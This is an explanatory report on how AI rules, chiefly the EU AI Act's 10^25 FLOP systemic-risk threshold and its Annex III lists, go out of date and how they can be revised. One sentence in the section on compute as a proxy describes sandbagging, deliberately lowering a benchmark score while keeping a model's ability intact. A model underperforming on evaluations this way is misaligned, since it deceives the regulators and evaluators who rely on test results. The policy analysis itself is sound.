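# How AI rules update their thresholds and lists of covered capabilities

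## What AI thresholds and lists measure, and why they go out of date

A threshold or list of covered capabilities determines which systems an AI law, treaty or company policy applies to. Drafters have to set it in advance, because developers need to know before they build a system whether the rules will apply to them. Developers then find cheaper ways to reach the same capabilities, and customers use models in ways nobody expected. Unless someone revises the threshold or list, the rule ends up covering systems the drafters weren't concerned about and missing ones they were.

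There are three common ways to fix coverage:

- A compute number. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) counts as posing systemic risk, unless its provider shows otherwise, once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations.
- A list of uses or risks. The same Act has separate duties for AI in named fields such as hiring and education, whatever the size of the model.
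- A described level of capability. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, spoke of models that pose a serious risk by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

A list goes out of date when a harmful use appears that isn't on it. A threshold based on a described capability stays meaningful for longer because it refers directly to the ability that causes concern, but someone has to test each model for that ability, and testers can disagree. A compute threshold is the easiest of the three to apply and probably the quickest to go out of date. It goes out of date because of two growth rates that researchers have tried to measure.

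### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, as it processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Chip speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that pace, a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

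A developer can estimate the total from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token the model makes a forward pass, in which it predicts what comes next, at a cost of about two operations per parameter. A backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, costs about twice as much, and the sum is six. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, put its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens:

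6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A fuller calculation, which includes the extra computation that long texts require, gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. In "mixture-of-experts" models, only part of the network processes each token, so the formula should count only the active parameters.

The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

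Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. For language models it is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of nearly 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, training would take about 67 days, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as usual for the largest runs.

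The two methods agree fairly well. Across 23 comparisons, their results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That difference hardly matters for thresholds set at powers of ten, except when a model is close to a threshold and the choice of method can determine whether the rule applies. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures and that the geometric mean of the two be used to decide.

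Deciding which computation to count is harder. In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training, the long initial run on general data, because later stages such as fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) usually took around 1% as much compute. The largest share they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on these later stages, a shift they admit they would not have expected a year earlier. They would count all compute that directly updates the finished model's parameters, as well as compute used to make training material specific to that model.

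They use AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that learned from games against itself, to show what a narrow count can miss. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11. A regulator who counted only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute.

### The case for compute as a proxy, and the case against

Training compute does not measure how dangerous a model is, which is what regulators want to know, but developers can estimate it before training. They plan large runs carefully because the runs are expensive, and Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final run that the model will cross a given compute threshold. Regulators can therefore learn about a model before it is trained, whereas they can test its abilities only during or after training.

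Outsiders can also roughly check a developer's compute figure. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and they can report this without seeing the model's design. A developer may escape this check by splitting a training run across several cloud companies. Training also costs more as compute rises. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in chip time and 10^26 about $70 million, so a threshold that high excludes university groups and most small firms.

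A developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold, and changes nothing else, gets a weaker model. But a developer can deliberately lower a benchmark score while leaving the model's underlying ability intact, which researchers call sandbagging.

The scientific argument rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls smoothly as training compute rises. Ability tends to increase as loss falls, though less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites the development of OpenAI's GPT-3, in which models could do almost no arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from scoring that gives no credit for nearly correct answers. The link between ability and risk is weaker still, because risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model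 and how well their targets can defend themselves.

Compute stands in for loss, loss for capability and capability for risk, and each link is imperfect. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They conclude that a compute threshold should work as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses it should have to notify the authorities and test the model, and most of the safeguards should then depend on the test results. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reaches much the same conclusion.

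Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher and the best-known critic of compute thresholds, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and capability is uncertain and changing, and that smaller models often outperform larger ones. She adds that nobody has given a clear scientific justification for the values governments chose, and that a compute count leaves out data quality and optimisation methods, which often drive capability. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks a threshold's limited role as a filter. Erben and colleagues accept that small models will come to do what once took large ones, and agree that regulators should give the public a transparent reason for the number they choose. They reply that EU officials can designate a dangerous small model individually, and that the threshold can be changed.

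Those replies make officials responsible for noticing the small model or changing the threshold in time. The case for using compute as a first filter holds up fairly well against Hooker's criticism. A case for leaving any particular threshold unchanged for years would not, but neither group of defenders argues for that.

The relationship between training compute and capability has weakened further since 2024, because capability increasingly comes from sources that training compute does not capture. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They expected any weakening of the proxy to be gradual. By 2025, Erben and colleagues wrote that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had already weakened. They cite a test of school-level mathematics on which models once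 needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Specialised fine-tuning raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68%, using about 2% more compute. This is one narrow test, and small models still seem to have a narrower range of capabilities than large ones.

Developers can also apply the computation after training, by letting the model work longer on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that this might make a model below a training threshold as powerful as models above it. The gains can level off, though. A model of GPT-4's standard given 100,000 times the usual computation per question might waste most of it. No simple amendment to the threshold fixes the problem, because a number that included this computation would depend on how each customer runs the model. The same model could then be above the threshold for one customer and below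 it for another. Erben and colleagues leave this computation out because it happens downstream of the developer.

Reuse of other models raises a similar difficulty. A small model can learn from text that a larger one wrote, and so benefit from much of the larger model's training compute without that compute appearing in its own total. If a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one, the total could be counted as 10^26 FLOP (the sum) or 10^25 FLOP (the largest single part). Erben and colleagues prefer the largest part because joining models adds less ability than the sum suggests, but they acknowledge that a developer could use this counting method to hide computation.

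### How a fixed number drifts

Even if everyone agreed on what to count, a fixed threshold would go wrong in two directions at once.

Algorithmic efficiency, the capability developers get from a given amount of compute, keeps improving. If it triples every year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP when legislators set the threshold would take a twenty-seventh of that, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, three years later. A developer could then build a model with the capability that worried the legislators and stay far below the threshold.

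Meanwhile, developers have kept increasing the compute used in their largest training runs. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If the largest run used 10^25 FLOP when the threshold began and growth continued at that rate, the largest run three years later would use 64 to 125 times as much compute. A new model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP would still exceed the threshold, although it used about 1% as much compute as the largest run.

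| Years after the threshold is set | FLOP needed for the original capability (efficiency triples yearly) | Largest training run, in FLOP (growth of 4 to 5 times yearly) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 to 5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.6 to 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^27 |

The two columns start at the same figure, and the ratio between them grows by a factor of 12 to 15 each year. After three years, the largest training run uses at least 1,700 times the compute needed to reach the old capability, so no single threshold can stay close to both.

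Lower training costs widen the group of developers concerned. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP would cost about $260,000, against $7 million for the original 10^25. They also cite a doubling of operations per dollar roughly every two years for machine-learning chips, which would bring the cost under $100,000 by the third year. Cheaper chips mean that many more people can afford to train a model of a given size, although they don't make that model any more capable or dangerous.

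The rate of efficiency improvement is the least certain figure in this calculation. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives an older figure, a gain equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. That is about 2.5 times a year, just below Barnett's range.

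Part of the spread probably comes from researchers measuring different things. Efficiency can only be measured against a fixed level of performance, and Heim and Koessler found no agreement in the field on which level to use. Loss changes smoothly with compute, but scores on practical tests can jump, which makes the compute needed to reach a given score seem to fall sharply within a short time. Researchers also disagree on when to measure. Fine-tuning and better prompting add a lot of ability for little compute, so an estimate that includes them will tend to show faster progress than one that stops after pre-training. Direct evidence is also scarce because, according to Erben and colleagues, experiments at the scale of the largest models are prohibitively expensive. They add that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, so an estimate can depend on which years it covers.

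The disagreement is large enough to matter to anyone setting a threshold. After one year, the compute needed for the original capability would be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP at the bottom of Barnett's range and 1.7 × 10^23 at the top. After three years at the top rate, it would be about 4.6 × 10^19, which one A100 chip at full speed could perform in less than two days. That is very hard to believe for general ability, which suggests that the highest estimates describe a short period or a particular kind of task and should not be compounded for years.

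A more modest disagreement would still be awkward. Erben and colleagues build their advice on the observation that training compute is growing faster than efficiency, though they call the measurement very uncertain. This holds if efficiency improves threefold a year. It fails if the true rate is anything above five, which takes in most of Barnett's range, and they name efficiency overtaking compute growth as one of two developments that could undermine their approach. (The other is a shift to improving existing models by cheap post-training, with little new compute at all.)

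### Whether to lower a threshold or raise it

Rising efficiency is the main reason to lower a threshold. If 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP now achieves the capability that used to take 10^25, a threshold meant to track that capability has to fall too. Heim and Koessler treat the pace of efficiency improvement as an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, because the danger from a given capability also changes. Defenders may use AI to find and repair the software flaws that attackers would exploit, and institutions may learn to cope with misuse. A model that was alarming at its release could then be tolerable a few years later, which is a reason to keep the threshold where it is or even raise it. Testing may also show that models just above the threshold are less risky than legislators feared. But the danger can also grow, if malicious users become more numerous or more able.

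The other reason to raise the threshold is that regulators have limited staff. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and each one could need expert assessment. Efficiency gains can add to this workload and so support a higher threshold, because they let more small firms and academics train capable models, which brings more of them under rules that legislators meant for large companies. Lowering the threshold to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP would also add to the workload, because it would cover older models that used that much compute inefficiently and never had the capability in question. Erben and colleagues note that regulators might then need to add a condition on the date of development to exclude such models.

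Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose, so better measurements alone would not settle the question. A threshold meant to cover every model with a certain capability should generally fall as efficiency improves, though society's adaptation may change this. One meant to track the current frontier should rise with the largest training runs. In the worked example, the threshold after three years would be near 3.7 × 10^23 for the first purpose and around 10^26 or 10^27 for the second.

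Erben and colleagues would use a compute threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because they think regulators learn most from systems that are doing something new. With a review every six months, they would set the threshold high enough to allow for training compute to double between reviews. Once a capability has spread to cheaper models, they would rely mainly on other rules and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

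Barnett, by contrast, considers a possible ban on training models that could cause a catastrophe or help to build others that could. Such a model does not become safer when newer ones overtake it, so the threshold has to fall whenever efficiency gains make it possible to train one below it. He expects lowering the threshold to stop working if efficiency gains continue unchecked, for example once a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

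## The European Union's training-compute threshold for systemic risk

The AI Act defines its most heavily regulated models by comparison with the current frontier, but it identifies them mainly by a fixed training-compute threshold, 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change this threshold without new legislation and must do so when technical progress makes it necessary. France, Germany and experts who advised the Commission on the Act have pressed for a higher threshold. By late 2026, nearly three years after legislators agreed on the Act, the Commission had apparently not changed the threshold.

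### How Article 51 classifies a model

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classified as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which officials judge using benchmarks and other technical tools (European Commission, *Article 51*, wording in force on 27 July 2026). These capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, as Vanschoren explains in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025).

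An unchanged model can meet this definition one year and fail to meet it the next, because other developers have released more capable models. But the definition is hard to apply, since someone has to test the model and compare it with others.

The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Because this number is fixed, the presumption gradually comes to cover models that no longer meet the definition. Llama 3.1 405B was close to the frontier in 2024. By late 2026 it was far behind, but its training compute was still nearly four times the threshold.

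"Systemic risk" has a narrower meaning in the Act than in ordinary speech. According to the definition on the *Article 51* page of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that keeps a copy of the Act online, the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must also be able to spread at scale and must significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. A danger that much weaker models pose to the same degree would seem to fall outside this definition, which complicates the proposals for criteria other than compute.

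A provider whose model is in this class must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. The office can demand information and access to a model, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market, according to the European Commission's page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

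### Notification and the provider's right to object

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The Act's preamble, quoted on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, justifies the early notice on the grounds that large training runs need planning.

Officials can learn from an early notice that a large model is coming, but they learn little about its risks because the model doesn't exist yet. Erben and colleagues therefore propose that providers notify in stages. A provider would send a short notice three to four weeks before training, once it has decided how much compute to allocate, then a fuller one when training ends and another when the model is final.

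Notification also starts a deadline for companies that have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document describing one way to comply with the Act. Under the code's text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, a signatory must confirm a safety framework within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The framework is a written account of how the company assesses and limits systemic risks.

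A provider that thinks the presumption is wrong can send its arguments with the notification. It must show that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of the model's specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it must reject them, and the model remains classified as having systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

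The timing of this right causes a problem for ageing models. Suppose a provider notifies a model of Llama 3.1 405B's size while it is still near the frontier. The provider can't credibly argue then that the model lacks frontier capabilities. Two years later it could, but Article 52 provides for arguments only at notification. The Act allows reassessment only of models that the Commission has designated by an individual decision. Their providers can request reassessment six months after the decision, if they have new and detailed reasons, and again six months after any refusal. A provider whose model was classified through the compute presumption has no such right, although its model is more likely to have been overtaken.

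The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list would show how many models the threshold covers and whether older models are ever removed. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), mentions no such list, and there is no clear sign that the Commission has published one since.

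### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model individually, whatever its training compute. It needs to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The first four, as listed on Prighter's *Annex XIII* page, are:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
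- the training compute, which officials can also infer from the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text.

The preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds the number of business users and end users and the model's degree of autonomy. In a Q&A, the European Commission gives capability evaluations, scalability and access to tools as further examples. The decision rests on an overall assessment, and no single criterion has to be met.

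The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who serve for two years. It can also designate a model that a provider should have notified it of but didn't. The panel's remit includes systemic risks and the classification of models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*.

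Designation is the Act's main answer to the objection that small models can be dangerous, but it has had little chance to work so far. The scientific panel first met only shortly before enforcement began in August 2026, so it could hardly have sent alerts during the first year of providers' duties. Its second regular meeting was on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission's announcement of enforcement named no designated models.

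### How the Commission can change the number

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". Better algorithms and more efficient hardware are given as examples of developments that could make this necessary. The same paragraph also covers adding benchmarks and indicators, and Article 52 separately empowers the Commission to update the criteria in Annex XIII.

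"Shall" makes this a duty, but "when necessary" lets the Commission judge when the duty arises. The Act doesn't set a date for reviewing the threshold, define a measure of the state of the art, or specify how far the two can drift apart before the Commission must act. The wording allows the threshold to be raised or lowered. Both examples of progress seem to support lowering it, although most of the pressure has been to raise it.

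Article 97 sets out the procedure, and the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XI* page gives it with the 2026 amendments. The Commission first consults experts chosen by each member state. It then adopts the delegated act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments are represented. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection from either one stops the act. If both say early that they won't object, the act can take effect sooner. Neither can use this procedure to rewrite the act or propose a different threshold.

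A delegated act can therefore take up to six months to enter into force after the Commission adopts it. Drafting and consultation take additional time, which Article 97 does not limit. The process is still much simpler than amending the AI Act itself, which would normally require a new Commission proposal and a vote by both Parliament and the Council.

The Commission's power to amend the threshold lasts for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on the power at least nine months before that period ends, by about the start of November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the period ends, by about the start of May 2029. Either can also revoke the power at any time. Any amended threshold would stay in force after a revocation, but further changes would need ordinary legislation.

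These rules protect Parliament and the Council from excessive changes by the Commission but offer little protection if it makes none. Governments can lobby for a new threshold, as several have, but only the Commission can start the procedure.

### Requests for a change since January 2025

France made the first known request for a review of the threshold. In a paper dated 20 January 2025, which Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) describe in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, its government asked the Commission to review the threshold urgently and set new values, criteria and indicators by 2 August 2025, when providers' duties would begin. The paper also called for a pause in EU legislation. The two requests are compatible because the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without new legislation.

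The Commission would have had to adopt an act by 2 February, less than two weeks after the date of the paper, to be sure of having it in force by 2 August even if Parliament or the Council extended the objection period. Without an extension, it had until early May.

On 10 July 2025, the Commission published the Code of Practice. The independent experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter issued a statement the same day, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. They had written the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, and had told the AI Office so repeatedly. The threshold may have been right when the Act passed and only a handful of models exceeded it, they wrote, but hundreds might do so within a few years. They suggested four remedies:

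- updating the threshold;
- giving providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption;
- exploring thresholds that use something other than compute, including capabilities;
- publishing enforcement priorities that limit the duties to risks specific to the frontier.

The statement calls for "updating" the threshold but gives no number. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) summarises this as a call to increase it, which must be what the drafters meant, since they complained that the threshold would cover too many models. They proposed a second remedy even though Article 52 already allows a provider to contest the presumption, so they evidently did not expect that procedure to be quick or dependable enough.

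Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that by the end of July Germany had joined France in wanting a higher threshold to ease the burden on the two countries' companies. He also named Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, among the experts who favoured a revision and a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission intended to tell member states about its plans for an update at the European AI Board's meeting on 18 September, where national governments would be represented. It preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

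Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025 with the threshold still at 10^25. No amendment followed that autumn, whatever the Commission told governments in September. In early February 2026, an internal Commission note set out which secondary measures under the Act the Commission would work on that year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on MLex having seen the note, lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the items given lower priority. It was unclear whether the Commission would still adopt lower-priority measures that year.

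Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months and saw a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable for companies.

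That summer, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act itself but did not change the threshold. The consolidated text of 27 July still sets it at 10^25, and the Commission does not seem to have adopted a delegated act on it in the months since.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep up with developments that autumn, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). She cited the scientific panel's advice as one of the ways it does so. The Commission had sent out questions about safety and security in late August, and her officials were then reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. That is at least twice the number of providers the code's drafters had planned for. The Commission has not named the companies, and some may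 have no model above the threshold, so the count doesn't prove that the drafters' assumption has failed.

By the panel's November meeting, France's request had been open for about 22 months. None of the delay came from the objection period, because no act seems to have reached that stage. The Commission has not fully explained the delay in public. Plausible reasons include its concern for predictability and a shortage of staff. It may also have found it hard to choose a number while its advisers disagreed on what the number was for.

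### The proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26

The most detailed published advice is a study by Erben and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. The centre published it on 10 October 2025 in a collection of external studies on how to apply the Act. The experts had worked with the AI Office between September 2024 and June 2025, so the Commission probably knew their main conclusions before providers' duties began. The studies contain their authors' opinions, and the editors warn readers not to treat them as the Commission's position.

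Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. They argue that 10^25 would cover too many models, including ones from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. They want officials to use their limited capacity on frontier models. Llama 3.1 405B would fall below the threshold they recommend. They admit there is no clear scientific answer to where the threshold should be, and say 10^25 may be reasonable if the aim is to cover a wider group of models.

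A single tenfold increase would soon be outdated. At growth of four- to fivefold a year, the largest training runs become ten times bigger in about 17 to 20 months. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 would have been as far from the frontier around the middle of 2025 as the original threshold was at the political agreement of December 2023. The proposal was therefore about right when the experts finished their work, but if growth has continued at that rate, it would be too low to maintain that distance by the end of 2026.

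The procedure for later changes matters more than the first new number, and the study describes several possible procedures. One is to tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for instance by keeping it one order of magnitude lower. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. No decision would be needed for each update. But developers could not be sure where the threshold would be when they finished training, and a leading company could influence it by choosing what to disclose. The rule would also not account for efficiency gains. The study mentions this procedure only as an option, and it is doubtful whether a power to amend a threshold allows the Commission to replace it with a formula.

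Another option is to review the threshold on a fixed schedule. The study's summary recommends two reviews a year, run by the enforcement authority with technical experts. Each would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much more capable recent models have become and how much more efficient algorithms have become. But companies might time their training or disclosures around the schedule, and a breakthrough could arrive just after a review.

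The detailed chapter tentatively favours continuous assessment by a dedicated body, which would build expertise and could react faster. However, this would give developers less certainty and require permanent staff. The summary partly reconciles the two recommendations by having the AI Office monitor developments continuously and call an extra review when needed.

Article 97 makes twice-yearly changes harder than the study suggests. An act adopted after a January review could take effect as late as July, when the next review would be due, and its replacement might not take effect until the following January. The Commission would therefore have to choose a threshold in January for the second half of the year. By the end of that period, the largest training runs might be four or five times bigger than when it decided. Annual changes would be easier to manage, but the Commission would have to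 forecast further ahead.

Developers also need notice of changes, because a large training run takes two to six months. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish non-binding forecasts of the threshold and avoid changing it in the middle of a run except in an emergency. This would address much of the objection about predictability, because developers can plan around a threshold that rises on a known path, probably more easily than around one that everyone expects to change at an unknown date.

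The study leaves several questions to policymakers. The main one is whether the Act should give officials early knowledge of new capabilities or cover every model that has a given capability. Officials also have to decide how to measure risk separately from capability, and how many models they can examine properly. The last question is whether public bodies could pay for experiments on algorithmic efficiency, in which researchers train models with and without an improvement to measure its effect. Without such evidence, a reviewer would have little basis for judging how quickly efficiency gains are weakening the threshold.

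### Adding benchmarks and the number of users

Two companion studies propose criteria that could be used alongside compute. Vanschoren's study is about safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of whether a model produces harmful output or behaves dangerously. He argues that general capability does not always indicate risk, since a model may score below the most advanced models on general tests and still help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon.

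He proposes two triggers, one for general capability and one for performance on safety benchmarks. To limit costs, officials would require the safety tests only for models that exceed a set level of capability or that developers intend for high-risk fields. This somewhat weakens the case for having safety tests at all, because a dangerous model that is below the capability level and not meant for a high-risk field would go untested.

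Vanschoren considers the tests for cybersecurity fairly mature, but those for harmful manipulation still at an early stage. He cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, many of which cover only a narrow aspect of safety or include questions written by other AI models, which can be unreliable. Developers may also train a model on public questions, so one large set, AI Luminate, keeps some of its questions private. He still wants human experts to attack models directly, a practice called red-teaming, because a fixed test can't cover every way of misusing them.

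The other study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025), proposes counting the people who interact directly with a model, whether through an app or a programming interface. Providers above a certain size would report these figures, and a model with enough users would be classified as posing systemic risk. The study gives bias as an example of a risk that grows with use. A slightly biased model with ordinary capabilities does little harm with a thousand users but might do a great deal with a hundred million.

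The Act's definition of systemic risk poses a problem for both proposals. It requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a widely used model with unremarkable capabilities doesn't obviously meet that condition. The Commission could reply that Article 51 lets it designate a model for an equivalent "impact", and that the preamble mentions the number of users. The code's drafters read the Act more strictly, as covering only risks at the frontier. On their reading, a model's reach can show how serious a frontier risk is, but it cannot justify covering a model far behind the frontier. Better benchmarks wouldn't resolve this legal disagreement.

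### Whether to raise, keep or supplement the threshold

The Act's definition supports a higher threshold. If high-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models, a presumption that covers models several generations old does not identify them well. Providers can rebut the presumption only "exceptionally", so if most of them could do so, that would suggest the rule was wrong.

Staffing is a practical reason for the same change. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. A year earlier, the code's drafters had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for enforcing the whole Act. How thoroughly 36 people can evaluate models depends on how many models there are, which is poorly known. Erben and colleagues' forecast, which uses data from the research organisation Epoch AI, ranges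 from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP over the year to August 2026. The low end would be manageable, but at the high end even the larger staff the drafters called for could not examine each model in any depth.

The French and German argument about the burden on local companies is weaker. The Code of Practice already calls for scrutiny in proportion to a model's risk, lets providers reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and allows for simpler compliance by smaller firms. The Commission could use these provisions to reduce the burden further without exempting anyone. The argument is also hard to separate from the two governments' interest in their own companies, although that doesn't make it wrong.

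The better argument for keeping the threshold at 10^25 is that it makes providers report their models. A provider above the threshold has to come forward and, if it objects, prove its case, whereas the Commission has to find a model below the threshold, gather evidence and justify designating it. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would end automatic notification for every model in between, while efficiency gains are making such models more capable. The shortage of staff is a weaker reason for raising the threshold than it first appears, because a unit too small to read all the notifications is probably also too small to search for dangerous models that nobody has reported.

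A lower threshold for notification and a higher one for the full duties would meet both concerns. Compute would then serve more as a first filter, which is the role most defenders of compute thresholds have in mind. The Commission has said that it could add thresholds as well as adjust the present one. But the Act attaches its heavier duties to a single class of model, so creating another class whose providers only had to notify would probably require new legislation. The AI Office could achieve something similar sooner through its enforcement priorities, by announcing that it would ask little of the providers of older models. Those providers would still have the same legal duties, however, and would depend on the office not changing its policy.

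Benchmarks and user numbers can't replace compute, because officials can't know either before a model is trained. They are better suited to finding models that the compute threshold misses. On the evidence so far, using them this way would be the most useful addition to the threshold. The case for 10^26 depends on it, because raising the threshold increases the number of dangerous models that officials must identify individually. The Commission's priorities for 2026 instead put a review of the number near the top and the criteria for systemic risk further down.

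## The European Union's lists of high-risk uses, banned practices and systemic risks

Many of the AI Act's duties depend on lists rather than the compute threshold. The Commission can change both the threshold and the list of high-risk uses by delegated act. Only Parliament and the Council can change the list of banned practices, by passing new legislation. The Code of Practice names four systemic risks and has no set timetable for revising them, but companies that sign it agree to look for other risks themselves.

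### High-risk uses in Annex III

Annex III of the Act covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. It lists specific uses under each, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Providers of these systems will have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight.

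Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use, or change one already listed, if two conditions are met. The system must be intended for one of the eight areas, and it must pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the uses already on the list. Officials have to consider:

- the system's purpose, how widely people are likely to use it and what data it processes;
- the harm it has already caused and the harm it could cause;
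- how far it acts without human control, and whether people can correct or reverse the outcome;
- how much the people affected depend on the outcome, and how vulnerable they are;
- the system's benefits, and the protection that other EU law already gives.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first yearly review of the lists, interprets Article 7 as requiring "a demonstrable and comparable risk" before a use can be added to the high-risk list. Neither a technology's novelty nor public concern is enough. The Commission also claims some discretion in applying the criteria. It has further discretion in comparing risks, because Article 7 doesn't specify which of the listed uses a new one has to match.

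To remove a use from the high-risk list, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection in EU law. The second condition could be hard to meet even for a use that has become fairly safe, unless another law covers the same harm.

The main limit on this power is that the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas. If good evidence emerged that AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or partners, were harming lonely users, the Commission could not add them by delegated act, because none of the areas obviously covers them. It would have to propose legislation to create or extend an area. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, it must review the specific uses every year, but the areas only by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that.

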